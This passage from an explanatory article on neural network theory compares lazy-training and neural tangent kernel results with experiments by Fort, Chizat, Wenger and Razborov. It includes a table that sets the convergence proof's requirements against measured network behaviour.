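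To find out whether these changes were useful, Fort and colleagues trained a network normally for some number of epochs, replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights, and continued training only that approximation. Starting the approximation at epoch zero gives the kernel method that the infinite-width theory describes. Starting it after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less. After 30 to 90 epochs, the approximation did about as well as a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

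Fixed features can work well on these images if the network has first learned those features from the data. A theory based on the network's initial random features leaves out this early learning, which accounts for most of the improvement.

Large steps explain only part of the real network's advantage over its linear approximation. Fort and colleagues also continued ordinary training with the lowest learning rate that converged within 1000 epochs. The real network still did better when they switched to this rate during the first few epochs, but the two did about equally well when they switched later.

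Chizat and colleagues also made an ordinary network lazy by training VGG-11 at its usual width and multiplying its output by factors from 1 to 10⁷. As the factor grew, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply and then levelled off, while the share of neurons that kept their on/off state rose towards 100%. This is strong evidence that normal training of VGG-11 is not lazy, but weaker evidence about the value of learned features, because training accuracy was again low.

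### Testing the conditions of a theorem

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested the conditions of Zhang, Martens and Grosse's theorem on natural gradient descent. The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) to be positive and the Jacobian J to be nearly constant around the starting weights. To test the second condition, Wenger et al. measured the change in J at random points on the edge of the region the theorem considers.

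The simplest network in the experiments was Du and colleagues' two-layer ReLU network, with 16 training inputs in two dimensions. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500. The Jacobian condition failed at every width tested, up to ten million neurons, and also failed for deeper networks on the same data. For a wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change in J was many orders of magnitude too large, and it grew with more images.

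The failure at ten million neurons does not contradict the theorem. Wenger and colleagues drew the inputs from a square and rescaled them to length 1, which puts all 16 on a quarter of a circle. The closest two are then typically less than 0.01 radians apart, so λ0 is below about 0.0016. For such data the theorem requires more than 10¹⁶ neurons, even before the constants and the factor 1/δ³ are included. The test therefore confirms that the theorem does not apply at practical widths. The measurements also do not show that natural gradient descent would fail, because the random points need not lie near the path that training takes.

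Wenger and colleagues trained networks on several tasks in a row and measured how far the weights moved relative to the length of the initial weight vector. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on rotated MNIST digits, this relative movement approached zero as the width grew. In wide residual networks trained to high accuracy on groups of classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, the relative movement stayed large, even at widths beyond those used in practice.

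Earlier work had found that wider networks forget less of their old tasks, and had suggested lazy training as the reason. Wenger and colleagues confirmed that extra width reduced forgetting in the two-layer network, but in the residual networks it did so only when they stopped training early. Residual networks trained to high accuracy on each task forgot more, even when they were wider.

Researchers still use the neural tangent kernel, but often for a different purpose. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes it as a diagnostic tool and reports that researchers have used the kernel of a finite network to study transfer learning, where a network trained on one task is adapted to another, and to search for good architectures. The kernel can be computed at any given moment, even if it changes during training.

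### Theorem and measurement side by side

Each neuron moves less in a wider network, both in the proof and in the experiments. But the proof requires this movement to be far smaller than the experiments suggest is necessary. The table compares the 2018 proof with Razborov's narrowest network for n = 1000 and d = 100. For the proof, it uses δ = 0.1 and λ0 = ½, the largest possible value, so the proof's true requirements are stricter than those shown.

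| Quantity | Du and colleagues' proof | Razborov's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | at least 1.6 × 10²² | 100 |
| Movement of a neuron | at most 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 on average |
| Share of pairs that switch | below 10⁻⁷ | 23% |
| Step size | at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Smallest eigenvalue of H | stays above λ0/2 | keeps 73% of its starting value |

The convergence argument needs only the condition in the last row, which the measured network roughly meets. The neurons moved about a billion times as far as the proof allows, but the eigenvalue fell by only about a quarter. The experiments on random data therefore suggest that the Gram matrix argument holds for a much broader class of networks than those whose H is nearly constant.

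The kernels of ordinary image networks change substantially within a few epochs, so a proof that relies on H staying nearly constant cannot describe how these networks train. It is harder to tell whether the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero during training, because the distance that Fort and colleagues used to measure this change depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues.
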